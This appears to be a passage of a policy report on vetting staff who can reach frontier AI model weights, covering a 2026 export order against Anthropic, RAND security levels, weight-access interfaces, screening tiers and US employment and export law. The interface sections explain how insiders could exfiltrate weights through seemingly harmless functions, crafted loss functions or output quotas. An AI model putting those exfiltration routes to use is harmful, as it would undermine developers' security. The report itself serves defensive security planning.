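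The order also treated allies no better than China. According to UBS's *What tighter US frontier model rules could mean for the AI trade*, researchers born in Britain and Canada were reportedly locked out, and a lasting rule could draw talent to developers outside the United States. Such a rule would hit foreign offices hardest. A similar order against Google would probably have cut off most of Google DeepMind's London staff from the company's newest models.

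The government treated OpenAI more mildly that month. At the government's request, OpenAI initially released its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of customers. Chief executive Sam Altman told staff in a memo that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to The Information. Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI and Anthropic Limit New AI Models to Trump-Approved Customers* quotes OpenAI's objection to making this the long-term default. Officials ended up approving a list of organisations for both companies, but no published account describes a limit on OpenAI's own foreign staff.

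### One company, in the middle of a dispute

Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court when the letter arrived, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth used the episode to repeat his criticism of the company. Officials insisted that the order was unrelated to that dispute. The freeze did not cover OpenAI's models, although the Financial Times noted that they had shown comparable abilities. Anthropic found in its own tests that several older and weaker models, including one from OpenAI, could find the same software flaws.

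Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under-secretary in charge of export controls, defended the decision before a House committee in July. He said it was based on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, and that the letter had not needed review by other departments (S&P Global, 2026).

Whoever is right, the dispute limits what the episode can show about researchers. An engineer who thought the government was punishing her employer might have felt more loyal to the company, and would have had good reason to wait for the dispute to end. Neither would be true if Congress or her employer made the exclusion permanent.

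The legal basis for the controls was also uncertain. A week before they ended, Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn them. Lawyers doubted that letting someone send prompts to a model counts as exporting it. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three advisory opinions in which the Commerce Department had treated remote use of cloud software as outside its control, and a bill in Congress that would give it the power it now seemed to be claiming. Harvard Law Review took a similar view, except for employees who work directly with the weights, because giving them access probably does release the technology.

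Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models whose makers don't cooperate before release. If the bureau used those tools on staff again, an order limited to people who handle the weights would affect far fewer researchers than one that covered every prompt, and it would be easier to defend in court.

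## Vetting only the people who can reach the weights

The June order applied to any foreign employee who might send a prompt to either of Anthropic's two new models. The main proposal for reducing the burden of vetting would cover far fewer people. A developer would identify who can read, copy or move its model weights, reorganise the work so that fewer people need that access, and limit intelligence-grade vetting to those who still do. Everyone else would use the models through software that never releases the weights. How much this would reduce the burden depends on how short the list can get before research suffers, while the protection it offers depends on how much of the developer's lead is in the weights.

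### Who could copy a model

A list of people who open the weights in their daily work would be too short. RAND's 2024 study treats as sensitive any code that can reach the weights, and any code or setting that affects the system's security. A full list would therefore include:

- researchers and engineers who train, fine-tune or debug the model
- infrastructure engineers who can log in to the machines that hold it
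- administrators who grant permissions or manage encryption keys
- engineers who can change the software that serves the model or monitors access to it
- staff of the cloud company that owns the servers
- technicians who can open the machines in the data centre
- staff of any customer that runs its own copy

An AI agent that works with an engineer's permissions can reach whatever she can, so anyone who can give that agent instructions should be vetted too.

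The developer also has to find every copy of the weights. At SL2, RAND accepts that researchers may copy weights to other servers and that some copies may go untracked, so the developer can't be sure who has access. At SL3, the developer keeps the weights in a few centrally managed places and stops employees from making more copies. It needs to do this before it starts vetting, or it could miss people who have access to a forgotten copy.

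Some outsiders do not need to be investigated. In confidential computing, a chip decrypts the weights only inside a protected area that the rest of the machine cannot read, which would shut out most cloud staff. The experts RAND consulted overwhelmingly favoured this approach. However, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues note in their draft rules for the top security level, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), that chip makers do not promise protection against physical attacks, so a technician who can open the machine is still a risk. Under the draft, someone with the highest company clearance would escort technicians the whole time, which is much cheaper than investigating everyone who might service the machines.

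### Interfaces that keep the weights in place

From SL3 upwards, RAND recommends that even authorised users not be able to read the weights directly, because anyone who can read the file can copy it. It suggests three ways for them to work without that access.

A developer can limit people to functions that its security team has checked. For ordinary use, the function accepts text and returns text. For fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further, one function runs inputs through the model and returns the results of its final layer. Another accepts gradients, which show how those results should change, and passes them back through the model. The security team also has to look for indirect copying. An engineer could collect all the weights by repeatedly calling a seemingly harmless function that returns a single weight. A researcher who can choose any loss function, the score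 that training tries to reduce, could design one that reveals the weights.

Researchers who need more freedom could run any code they like in a secure environment that limits how much data comes out. RAND's example is a quota of 1 gigabyte a month per researcher, for at most 50 accounts. A thief with that quota would need 83 years to remove a one-terabyte model. But a compressed copy or part of the model might be good enough for the thief, so RAND advises treating the file as a tenth of its actual size or less. At a tenth, one thief would need about eight years, and 50 people working together would need two months.

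The quota therefore protects well against a lone insider but poorly against a hacker who has taken over many accounts. RAND also suggests limiting the total output to 1 percent of the file's size a year. That would fix this weakness, but 50 researchers would have to share 10 gigabytes a year.

The last option is a room with an isolated network, where engineers can work freely with the weights but cannot take storage devices in or out. It suits the most demanding work, but it costs more and is harder to expand.

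### How short the list can get

At SL3, RAND recommends that no more than 100 people have output-limited access, no more than 50 have access to an isolated network with the weights, and no more than 20 can make copies. The groups could overlap, so the maximum total would be between 100 and 170 people, depending on the overlap. Permissions would expire unless renewed.

These limits are recommendations, and they don't vary with a company's size. RAND did not publish a count of how many people can reach the weights at any developer. The 32 experts it interviewed, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies, disagreed strongly about the right number. Some insisted that weights could not be secure unless a developer cut its access list to the low tens of people. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or not worthwhile. RAND thinks better interfaces can remove much of the conflict,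 because a researcher who can do her work through a safe function doesn't need to be on the list.

### What RAND asks of the people who remain

The requirements for staff become much stricter at SL3, the first level designed to stop insiders.

| Level | Who may reach the weights | Main measures for staff |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Relevant groups of employees | Security training for new staff |
| SL2 | The whole relevant development team | Regular training, practice phishing attacks, monitoring software on devices |
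| SL3 | Up to 100, 50 or 20 people, depending on the type of access | Background checks for all employees, and extensive screening every six months for those with access |
| SL4 | Employees only, with extra approval to enter the area where the weights are | Separate insider-threat programmes for general staff and for people with direct access |
| SL5 | Nobody working alone | Protection equivalent to Top Secret rules, plus personal security for people who handle sensitive material |

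The six-monthly screening at SL3 also covers people with access to other sensitive systems, so it would include more than the 100 or so people who work with the weights. RAND does not specify what "extensive" screening includes, so a developer must decide how closely it should resemble a clearance investigation. RAND also wants all staff trained to report suspicious behaviour, and cites a Pentagon study of employees convicted of taking data. In almost 40 percent of those cases, other people had noticed something worrying before the arrest.

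At SL4, people with direct access to the weights would come under a scheme like the Personnel Reliability Program, which the Pentagon uses to check that people who work with nuclear weapons remain dependable. Everyone else with access to internal systems would come under a programme like those the government requires of agencies that hold classified data. RAND also recommends vetting investors, who could press a company to weaken its security. None of these measures depends on an employee's nationality, though a developer that copied the Top Secret rules exactly at SL5 could end up with a citizenship rule.

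### Three ways to grade staff

RAND's scheme mostly separates people with access from people without it. A scale with more levels would let a developer vet people with intermediate access more lightly, and there are three detailed models for such a scale.

Before investigating a candidate, the US government grades the position by how much damage its holder could do to the agency's work through misconduct and how badly, if at all, they could harm national security. The grade determines the depth of the investigation. Under the same system, an AI developer would rank a junior engineer who could copy the weights above a vice-president of marketing.

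This method does not single out access to the weights. A researcher who knows how to train the next model could do great damage without copying a file, so she would probably get a high grade too.

**The SL5 Standard.** Thiergart and colleagues would assign every job one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, based on its access to the most capable models and to critical infrastructure. The obligations increase with the level:

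- SenL-1 and SenL-2 staff sign a non-disclosure agreement and accept monitoring.
- SenL-3 staff also report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs.
- SenL-4 staff also give notice of travel and need a second person's authorisation for critical operations.
- SenL-5 staff, who are custodians of the weights, also follow special handling rules and accept restrictions after they leave.

The company would rescreen SenL-1 staff every 18 months and SenL-5 staff every 13. Interviews with the employee and referees would begin at SenL-4. But employees at every level would fill in a "Private SF-86", a disclosure form modelled on the government's questionnaire, and the company would check their answers against sources it can lawfully use. This would lose some of the benefit of grading, because all staff would face the same worry about mistakes on forms that has put some scientists off federal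 grants.

The draft's rules on entering buildings could mean that many more people need top-tier clearance. Only SenL-5 staff may enter a "Red Zone" without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Red Zones cover every access point to the protected network and every place where a company handles protected information, which includes secret research as well as weights. Read literally, the rules would require a researcher who never touched the weights to have either SenL-5 clearance or a SenL-5 colleague beside her all day. The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, which appears to be a later version of the screening rule, refers only to people with unescorted access to "Weight Enclaves", the isolated systems that hold the weights. At a large developer, the draft could apply to hundreds more people than the later version.

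The later version also describes two ways to vet the highest tiers. The government could investigate and decide, which would give the strongest assurance but might need new legal authority, or the company could run the SenL system itself. Thiergart and colleagues call SenL the strongest feasible private imitation of a government clearance, but they list whether any private system is enough for SL5 as an open question. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to reach that level that includes personnel security.

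Just Security's proposal is much lighter for most employees, who would not have to fill in a long questionnaire. The middle of its three tiers covers people who query unreleased models. It borrows a review of "substantive contacts" from US arms-export rules, in which the reviewer looks for regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with their agents or citizens, business or financial ties, and other signs that someone might pass technology on.

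This middle tier could be the largest at a frontier developer, because most researchers probably use unreleased models every week. A researcher who regularly phones her parents in Shanghai has continuing contact with Chinese citizens, so her vetting result would depend on whether a reviewer recognised the calls as ordinary. Just Security also recommends that developers log employees' prompts to internal models and the models' outputs, since a model can produce controlled information that no stored file contains.

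Its top tier includes people who can disable a model's safeguards, even if they cannot copy the weights. That makes sense if the danger is misuse, because an employee could do serious harm with an unrestricted model inside the company.

| | US government jobs | SL5 Standard | Just Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for the grade | Damage the jobholder could do | Access to capable models and critical systems | Harm the person's access could cause |
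| Lightest checks | Basic suitability investigation | Private SF-86 and periodic criminal checks | Legal status and government lists |
| Heaviest checks | Top Secret investigation with interview | Private SF-86, interviews and intensive monitoring | Questionnaire, SEAD-4 criteria and continuous vetting |
| Who gets the heaviest | Staff who could do most harm to national security | Custodians of the weights | People who can move weights or disable safeguards |

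For a developer that mainly wants to keep its foreign researchers, the Just Security design is the best starting point, because it puts the fewest demands on people with little access and decides most cases on contacts and conduct. Nationality would still determine some. US arms-export rules set a policy of refusing licences for Chinese nationals, so Just Security expects that developers may have to exclude them from work meant to draw weapons-related answers from a model, though not from all work with the models. The design is also the least detailed of the three, and the SL5 Standard is more useful for the top tier, where a company needs rules about escorts, second approvals and repeat screening.

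### Research that needs the raw weights

People often don't need access to a model's weights, even when the software they use does. The software running a model must read the weights to answer any question, but the user sees only the answer. The table applies this distinction to the main kinds of research, using the interfaces in RAND's study. The entries in the middle column are judgements.

| Work | Does the researcher need raw weights? | What she could do without them |
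|---|---|---|
| Testing a model's abilities | No | Use a text interface |
| Trying new methods on small models | No | Have full access to models not worth stealing |
| Fine-tuning | Usually not | Use functions the security team has checked |
| Studying a model's internal workings | Often | Run code with limited output |
| Fixing problems in the main training run | Often | Submit code for others to run |
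| Copying a model to a new data centre | Yes | Nothing |

The hardest case is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. RAND acknowledged in 2024 that popular interpretability and debugging tools fail all of its tests because they give full access to the weights.

An output limit would also change how interpretability researchers work. If a hypothetical model had 100 layers and produced 10,000 two-byte numbers per layer for each token (a word or part of a word), recording them all would take 2 megabytes per token. A 1-gigabyte monthly quota would cover 500 tokens, or a bit less than 400 words. Researchers would have to do the analysis inside the secure environment and take out only the results, such as a chart. That is possible, but they would need to know in advance what to look for.

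Thiergart and colleagues would go further and ban interactive coding, in which a researcher runs a few lines, looks at the result and tries something else, on the systems that hold the weights. All code would have to be tested and cryptographically signed before it ran there. This would do little to hinder routine training jobs but would greatly hinder exploratory research, where a person might try 30 ideas in an afternoon. Much interpretability research aims to make models safer, so a strict rule would also hinder some safety work.

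A developer could avoid much of that cost by vetting only interpretability researchers and giving them an isolated room. About half of them would probably be ineligible for government clearances, but a developer that ran its own vetting could admit the foreign nationals among them. Either way, most other researchers could continue most of their work, and the earlier estimates suggest that they would be much less likely to resign than people shut out of frontier research.

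### Whether a small group would slow everyone else

Moving researchers away from the weights creates work for the people who still have access. Suppose 20 people may run jobs on the weights by hand, each job takes two of them half an hour, and each person has 30 hours a week for this work. Together they could handle 600 jobs a week. If 500 researchers each sent two requests a week, the backlog would grow by 400 a week. If checked functions handled 70 percent of the requests automatically, only 300 would need a person and there would be no backlog. The size of the cleared group therefore matters less than how much of the work software can do without it, and a developer should build the software interfaces before it cuts the list of people with access.

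Some delay would remain. At SL3, RAND requires two people to approve any change to sensitive code and a security review before sensitive actions, which it warns may take significant time. At SL4, changes to the software that controls access must wait at least 24 hours so that more people can spot a malicious one. RAND does not estimate how much these rules would slow research. It reports that experts disagreed most about the measures that would reduce productivity and collaboration the most.

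Data centres limit how small the vetted group can be. A site that needs two cleared people inside at all times must fill 336 hours a week, which takes more than eight full-time staff, or about ten after allowing for holidays and illness. Three such sites would need about 30 people, not counting researchers. Experts who want to cut the list to the low tens must either leave these staff off it or rely on hardware that keeps the weights secret from them.

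A small group is also vulnerable to departures. If three of 20 custodians left in a month and their replacements needed Top Secret clearances, the developer would wait about eight months for each replacement, so it would be better to keep a few extra people cleared. The delay also affects the SL5 Task Force's aim that developers should be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. A developer that relied on government clearances would have to start the paperwork before it made that decision.

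A shorter list also makes it easier for a foreign intelligence service to choose whom to approach, if the service can find out who is on it. Twenty people who can copy a model are easier to study, bribe or threaten than 500. RAND proposes bodyguards and counterintelligence support at SL5 partly in response to that danger. The two-person rule also helps, because a spy would have to recruit both people or deceive one of them.

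### Algorithmic insights

A researcher without access to the weights may still know how to build the next model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, extends the weights framework to this kind of knowledge. According to the study, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A competitor that stole a year's worth of those methods could therefore reach the same performance with about a third of the computing power.

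Stolen weights are useful immediately but give the thief only one model, while stolen methods can improve every later model if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to apply them. Methods are also easier to steal. The transformer, the design behind most language models, is simple enough that someone could have leaked it in a phone call, which an output limit on a server would not have prevented.

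Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, that match the five levels for weights. Each includes the measures below it.

| Level | Main measures for staff |
|---|---|
| ISL1 and ISL2 | Security training, sharing only within teams that need the information, formal exit procedures |
| ISL3 | Background screening for people in insight-heavy roles, separate compartments for different secrets, software that flags unusual behaviour |
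| ISL4 | Approval for foreign travel, disclosure of relationships that could expose someone to pressure, compulsory holidays, searches on leaving secure areas |
| ISL5 | A government clearance or equivalent, no remote work, and possibly housing on site |

They say that a company might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2. This is very close to the weight-access-only proposal, which would screen the people who could copy a model and rely on everyone else's discretion. But ISL2 is not designed to stop insiders. A developer that wanted ISL3 for its insights would have to screen much of its research staff, although a commercial background check could be enough.

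ISL5 would restrict far more researchers. Only people cleared by a single country could access the protected insights, which could not be routinely shared with foreign staff. On the central estimate, 53 percent of a US developer's researchers could not get an American clearance and would lose access to those insights. A company with offices in San Francisco and London would have to choose one country's clearance system for each secret and keep that secret from the other office.

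The requirements for ISL4 are less clear. The summary lists "government-standard personnel vetting" among the measures for ISL4 or ISL5, but the detailed list for ISL4 does not require clearances. If ISL4 did require them, a developer would face the ISL5 exclusions when defending against the ordinary operations of leading state hackers, which are far more common than their top-priority ones. The detailed list is probably the better guide, since the text on ISL4 describes cleared staff as an ISL5 addition.

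At ISL4 the main defence is to limit what each person knows. The developer divides its secrets into compartments with separate encryption keys, so a spy in one team learns only that team's methods. This reduces the need to be sure of everyone's loyalty, but it makes research harder, because new ideas often come from combining methods from different teams. A foreign researcher might keep her job but lose the discussions with other teams that made it worthwhile to her.

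There is little evidence on these costs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues drew on 20 experts, including one specialist in AI research and one in AI safety. Most of the others worked in security, so the group was better placed to judge how secrets leak than how much compartments would slow research. Even so, its members agreed that the strictest measures would be expensive, and disagreed mainly about whether protecting the insights was worth the expense.

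A developer can vet people more closely for some methods than for others. The most useful guides are how many people need a method and how long competitors would take to find it. Vetting six people closely costs little if the method they know should stay valuable for two years. But clearing 400 people to use a method that competitors will probably discover within months would take longer than the method would stay secret.

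## What the law lets a private employer ask

Federal agencies vet applicants under executive orders and security statutes, but a company that uses their methods to vet people with access to its weights is still bound by ordinary labour, privacy and discrimination laws. Most frontier developers have their headquarters in California, where those laws are unusually strict. The table shows how much of the Top Secret clearance process a company there could copy without government help.

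| Part of a clearance | Could a California developer copy it? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Citizenship rule | Only if a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it | Discrimination law |
| Questionnaire | Mostly | No questions about past cannabis use, and none about health before a job offer |
| Record checks | Partly | No access to intelligence files |
| Interviews with referees | Yes | Candidates can see an outside firm's report |
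| SEAD-4 criteria | Mostly | Foreign ties must not stand in for national origin |
| Polygraph | No | Federal and state bans |
| Continuous vetting | Partly | No access to government databases |

Export law complicates this, because it sometimes obliges a developer to treat foreign persons differently from everyone else.

### Citizenship and national origin

A section of US immigration law, 8 U.S.C. 1324b, bans employers with more than three staff from rejecting or firing people because of their citizenship status. It protects US citizens, refugees, people with asylum and most permanent residents, but not people on work visas. A permanent resident loses the protection if she does not apply for citizenship within six months of becoming eligible. This deadline matters for researchers from China and India, who would have to give up their original nationality to become US citizens. A Chinese engineer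 who keeps her green card for ten years so that she can visit her parents without a visa has no claim under this section if an employer rejects her for not being a citizen.

The ban does not apply where a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires the discrimination, or where the Attorney General finds it essential for an employer to do business with an agency. A developer with a classified contract may therefore reserve the jobs on that contract for citizens, but it may not reserve its other jobs for them just because it believes citizens are safer.

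*NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story reprinted in The Jerusalem Post, reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) is considering whether people in the AI industry should need clearances for sensitive work on cryptography. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused such research at the agency's request. Reuters could not determine whether the proposals would become formal requirements. A company that hired only citizens for this work would fall within the exception if the government imposed the rule by regulation, but it would have a much weaker defence against a green-card holder it had turned away if the NSA had merely asked.

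Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination by national origin in hiring, promotions and assignments, and it protects people of any citizenship. The Supreme Court held in 1973 that refusing to hire non-citizens does not by itself break Title VII, but using citizenship as a pretext for excluding people of Chinese origin would. Title VII also has an exception for jobs subject to a national security requirement under a federal statute or executive order. That exception covers agencies' clearance decisions but not a company's own clearance-style vetting, so a naturalised engineer rejected by a developer after private vetting can sue more easily than one refused by an agency.

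The legal risk is fairly low if a developer asks everyone in a given role about foreign relatives, travel and money and judges all the answers by the same standard. Sending only staff with Chinese surnames for a second interview would be illegal. Even identical questions will lead to more rejections among foreign-born staff, and employees can challenge that pattern, in which case the company must show that its criteria are necessary for the job. President Trump told federal agencies in 2025 to stop giving priority to such claims, but private lawsuits remain possible. Necessity is much easier to show for 50 people who can copy the model weights than for a research staff of 2,000.

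People on work visas have some protection too. Section 1981, an 1866 civil-rights law, bars racial discrimination in contracts, and some courts also apply it to discrimination based on citizenship. In 2024 the federal appeals court that covers California allowed a US citizen to sue Meta under it for allegedly preferring workers on visas. The same reasoning would probably protect a non-citizen rejected only for not being a US citizen.

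### The SpaceX case

In the best-known test of these rules, the Justice Department sued SpaceX in August 2023 for discouraging refugees and people with asylum from applying for jobs, and for rejecting those who did, between 2018 and 2022. SpaceX had said in job postings that export law allowed it to hire only citizens and green-card holders. The department replied that the law did not require SpaceX to exclude refugees and people with asylum, because they may handle export-controlled technology without a licence, just as citizens may. The jobs at issue included those of cooks, baristas and dishwashers as well as rocket engineers.

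No judge ruled on the hiring policy. SpaceX won an injunction by arguing that the system of in-house government judges hearing the case was probably unconstitutional, according to Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Suit Over Alleged SpaceX Immigrant Hiring Bias Dropped* (2025). The Justice Department dropped the case a month after President Trump returned to office, and an administrative judge dismissed the complaint "with prejudice" on 24 February 2025, so the department cannot bring it again. A Texas court then dismissed SpaceX's own suit as moot, according to Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DOJ drops case against SpaceX for discriminatory hiring practices against immigrants*.

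A developer should not treat this outcome as permission. The statute has not changed, rejected applicants can still file charges, and a later administration could sue over new conduct. The current administration is less likely to enforce the law on behalf of refugees, but a vetting policy will probably still be in place after that administration leaves office.

The Justice Department has also pursued companies over how they collect the information. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 after the department accused it of combining export checks with the I-9 process and demanding unnecessary documents from permanent residents. Federal law allows I-9 forms to be used only for enforcing immigration law and a few fraud statutes, so using them to sort staff by export status is risky, even though the forms already contain the information. A developer should ask about export status on a separate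 form, accept the employee's choice of reasonable proof, and limit who can see the answers.

### Polygraphs and personal questions

The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bans most private employers from requiring, requesting or suggesting that an applicant or employee take a lie-detector test. A company investigating a specific loss, such as a theft or industrial espionage, may ask an employee to take one if she had access to the missing property and the company reasonably suspects her. She can refuse, and the company may not dismiss her solely because of the refusal or the result. California law also forbids employers from making such a test a condition of employment.

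The act exempts government employers and lets some agencies test contractors' staff for counterintelligence purposes. A researcher on a classified project at a developer might have to take a polygraph for an agency, while the company could not routinely ask the colleague who manages its weights to take one. The ban on routine testing probably makes private vetting less off-putting to applicants, but it also removes a possible deterrent to spying.

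A private questionnaire must also be narrower than the SF-86. Since 2024, California has barred most employers from asking applicants about past cannabis use, except for jobs that require a federal background investigation or clearance. Federal disability law prevents employers from asking about health conditions before they make a job offer, and restricts such questions afterwards. Employers can examine debt more easily. California limits their use of credit reports, but Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2023), a law firm's guide for employers, lists jobs with access to confidential information among the exceptions, which should include jobs with access to model weights.

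### When a candidate can read the report

California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA) governs reports on a person's character, reputation and way of life that an employer buys from an outside firm. The federal definition of such a report covers only information from interviews with people such as neighbours and colleagues. Under ICRAA, the employer must disclose the investigation's nature and scope in writing and obtain the candidate's written consent. If she asks for a copy, the employer must send one within three business days of receiving the report, according to Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1786.16*. She may also inspect the firm's file on her, though the firm can usually withhold the identities of people it interviewed, according to Justia's *2009 California Civil Code* (2009).

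Tom Lyons, a former CIA officer who co-founded the 2430 Group, which helps companies resist economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that ICRAA can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence. According to Just Security, he argued that employers should not have to share a counterintelligence assessment with the candidate. A spy who read one would learn what the company had noticed and which contacts to hide next time.

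ICRAA places few limits on background investigations by an employer's own staff, according to the text in Justia's *2010 California Code* (2010). The main exception is public records, such as court files, which the employer must share with the person even if it collected them itself, under Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1786.53*. A developer with its own investigators could therefore interview a candidate's former colleagues and keep its assessment confidential. The big developers can afford to do this. OpenAI's head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, as Constantin notes. ICRAA's notice and copy rules also do not apply when an employer orders a report because it suspects someone of wrongdoing, but this exception does not cover routine screening.

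Keeping the assessment confidential makes mistakes harder to catch. Suppose an investigator confuses a candidate with someone of the same name who worked at a military laboratory in Wuhan. She could correct the error in a day if she saw the report, but if the company did the research itself and kept it private, she might never learn why she lost the job.

Even a skilled in-house vetting team would miss a lot. Lyons (2026) pointed out in *Written Testimony Before the Senate Judiciary Committee* that a company has no way to know whether a new employee draws a second salary from a programme tied to the Chinese military. US law does not require foreign organisations to disclose such programmes. Intelligence agencies may know about some of these payments, but developers can't search their files.

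### Deemed exports and technology control plans

Two sets of federal rules can require a licence before a foreign employee sees certain technology. The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover commercial technology that also has military uses. The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover weapons and related technical data. Both treat the disclosure as a "deemed export" to the employee's country, but they determine that country differently. The EAR use the most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence, whereas the ITAR count every citizenship the person has ever held. If an engineer was a Chinese citizen and is now a Canadian citizen, the disclosure counts as an export to Canada under the EAR and to both Canada and China under the ITAR.

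Companies that handle such technology usually manage access through a technology control plan. Just Security lists the six elements that the Commerce Department looks for:

- commitment from management
- physical security
- information security
- personnel screening
- training
- self-evaluation

At an AI developer, a plan might state which projects involve controlled technology, which staff may join them, how the company checks those staff, and who investigates a breach. Most employees would never need controlled information, so the plan would barely affect them.

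The screening element need not depend on nationality. Under ITAR section 126.18, nationality alone does not prohibit access to defence technology. Certain employers can rely on a clearance from their own government or screen staff for substantive contacts with restricted countries. Just Security borrows the contacts test for its middle tier. But the State Department wrote section 126.18 for foreign companies that already have permission to receive American defence technology, such as a British aircraft manufacturer with employees from several countries. A developer in San Francisco can copy the test, but passing it would not exempt its foreign staff from licence requirements.

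The test is also harder on people with ties to China than it first appears, because under section 126.18, substantive contacts with people from China or any other listed country create a presumption that the employee might pass technology on. A private developer would do better to treat such contacts as a reason to ask more questions.

Both sets of rules restrict Chinese nationals the most. Exceptions in the EAR let nationals of partner countries receive some controlled technology without a licence, but no comparable exception covers China. Under the ITAR, the State Department's policy is to deny licences for Chinese nationals. A British researcher might therefore start work on a controlled project immediately, while a Chinese colleague in the same job waits for a Commerce licence or, if the work involves weapons data, cannot join at all.

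A Commerce licence application covers one person. The employer describes the technology and submits the employee's CV, which officials examine for signs that she might pass the technology on. They can approve the application on condition that the company follows its control plan. The employee must stay away from the controlled work until officials decide. An executive order gives the government 90 days to resolve an application or refer it to the President, not counting time spent waiting for more information.

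The paperwork would be manageable if only a few people had access to the weights. If 100 people had access and their mix of nationalities matched the earlier estimate for research staff, 25 to 33 of them would be foreign persons. The developer would file at most 33 applications, and fewer if exceptions covered some of the staff. If the same control applied to 2,000 researchers, the developer could need 500 to 660 applications.

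### Whether weights are controlled technology

In January 2025, the Biden administration's Commerce Department issued the AI diffusion rule. It mostly limited exports of advanced chips, but it also created the first export control written specifically for model weights. That control covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, unless anyone could download their weights. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but on 13 May the department announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it.

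The Commerce Department has not replaced it with a general control on model weights. It instead issued an order by letter to one company, Anthropic, in June 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Ten days earlier, the President had signed an executive order that expressly ruled out a mandatory licensing scheme for new models under its voluntary testing framework, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. Commerce used separate powers against Anthropic, so that exclusion did not protect the company's foreign staff.

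A developer must therefore work out for itself whether a Chinese engineer needs a licence to handle its weights. It has to decide whether the weights, training code or hardware designs she would see fall under an existing control, and it can ask Commerce for a formal classification if it is unsure. It must also consider the model's outputs, because a researcher who tests an unreleased model's knowledge of weapons could receive controlled information in an answer, even if the weights are uncontrolled.

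Publishing a general rule would make the burden of vetting easier to predict. It could also increase it, because a licence requirement for all frontier weights would apply to every foreign person on the access list.

### The government's offer to help with vetting

Government help could fill the biggest gap in private vetting, the lack of access to intelligence files. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which the President signed on 5 June, directs the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA to form partnerships with "willing" companies to protect advanced AI. These partnerships may include threat intelligence, joint security tests and help with personnel vetting. The agencies had until 3 October 2026 to form them.

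Neither the agencies nor the developers had publicly described a vetting programme by early December. Most of their known cooperation concerns models. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the NSA has taken a key role in the government's voluntary testing programme, but that its deputy director did not say which companies were taking part. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that many details of the government's arrangements with developers are confidential. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) likened the NSA's dealings with the industry to a secret regulatory regime. Some vetting help may therefore already exist out of public view.

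Just Security favours the offer and suggests that an agency check a candidate against its own files and give the developer only a recommendation. The evidence would stay with the government, so the developer would have no counterintelligence report to disclose to the candidate under ICRAA. The agency might also know about the second salary that Lyons described. Just Security also suggests that Congress override ICRAA's procedural rules for a small set of sensitive AI jobs, which would help companies that use outside investigators even if no agency took part.

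A recommendation would not solve the discrimination problem. A developer could not use it to justify a citizens-only rule, because it is not a law, regulation, executive order or government contract. If a rejected candidate sued for national-origin discrimination, the developer might have to defend a decision based on evidence it had never seen. The agencies could reduce this risk by agreeing in advance to confirm in court that they had made the recommendation and that it did not rest on national origin.

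One objection is that the arrangement would give the state influence over private hiring. Taking part is voluntary, but the same memorandum directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its main policies. Those policies concern how the government buys and uses AI, so declining help with vetting would not clearly violate them. A company with large defence contracts might still hesitate to refuse, or to hire someone after an agency advised against it. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the civil-liberties group EPIC criticises the memorandum more generally, accusing the White House of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy.

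The lack of any appeal against errors is a more serious problem. Someone refused a clearance by an agency normally receives written reasons and can appeal, but NSPM-11 provides no such procedure for a company's employees. Like most presidential memoranda, it also creates no rights that anyone could enforce in court. An engineer could lose a job because of a mistaken recommendation without ever learning that the government had made one. A better design would require the developer to tell her that the government had advised against her, and let her ask a different official to review the file. The government already takes complaints from travellers who believe they are on the no-fly list by mistake.

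### Two applicants for the same job

Suppose a San Francisco AI developer with no classified contracts needs an engineer to maintain the servers that hold its model weights. Two equally qualified Chinese citizens apply. Lin received a green card in 2024, and Zhao works for another company on an H-1B visa. Both phone their parents in Nanjing every week.

| Stage | Lin, permanent resident | Zhao, H-1B visa |
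|---|---|---|
| Rejection for not being a citizen | Illegal | Not banned by 1324b, but risky under Section 1981 |
| Rejection for being of Chinese origin | Illegal | Illegal |
| Review of foreign contacts | Same questions and criteria | Same questions and criteria |
| Commerce licence | Never needed | Needed if the job involves controlled technology |
| Work with weapons data | Allowed | Effectively barred |
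| A new order like the one in June 2026 | Keeps access | Loses access |
| Top Secret clearance | Not eligible | Not eligible |

The developer can ask both applicants, Lin and Zhao, to complete the same questionnaire and have its own investigators speak to their former managers. If both call their parents every week, investigators should ask them the same follow-up questions, such as whether either parent works for the state and whether anyone has asked about the applicant's job. The same answers should raise no more concern about Zhao than about Lin.

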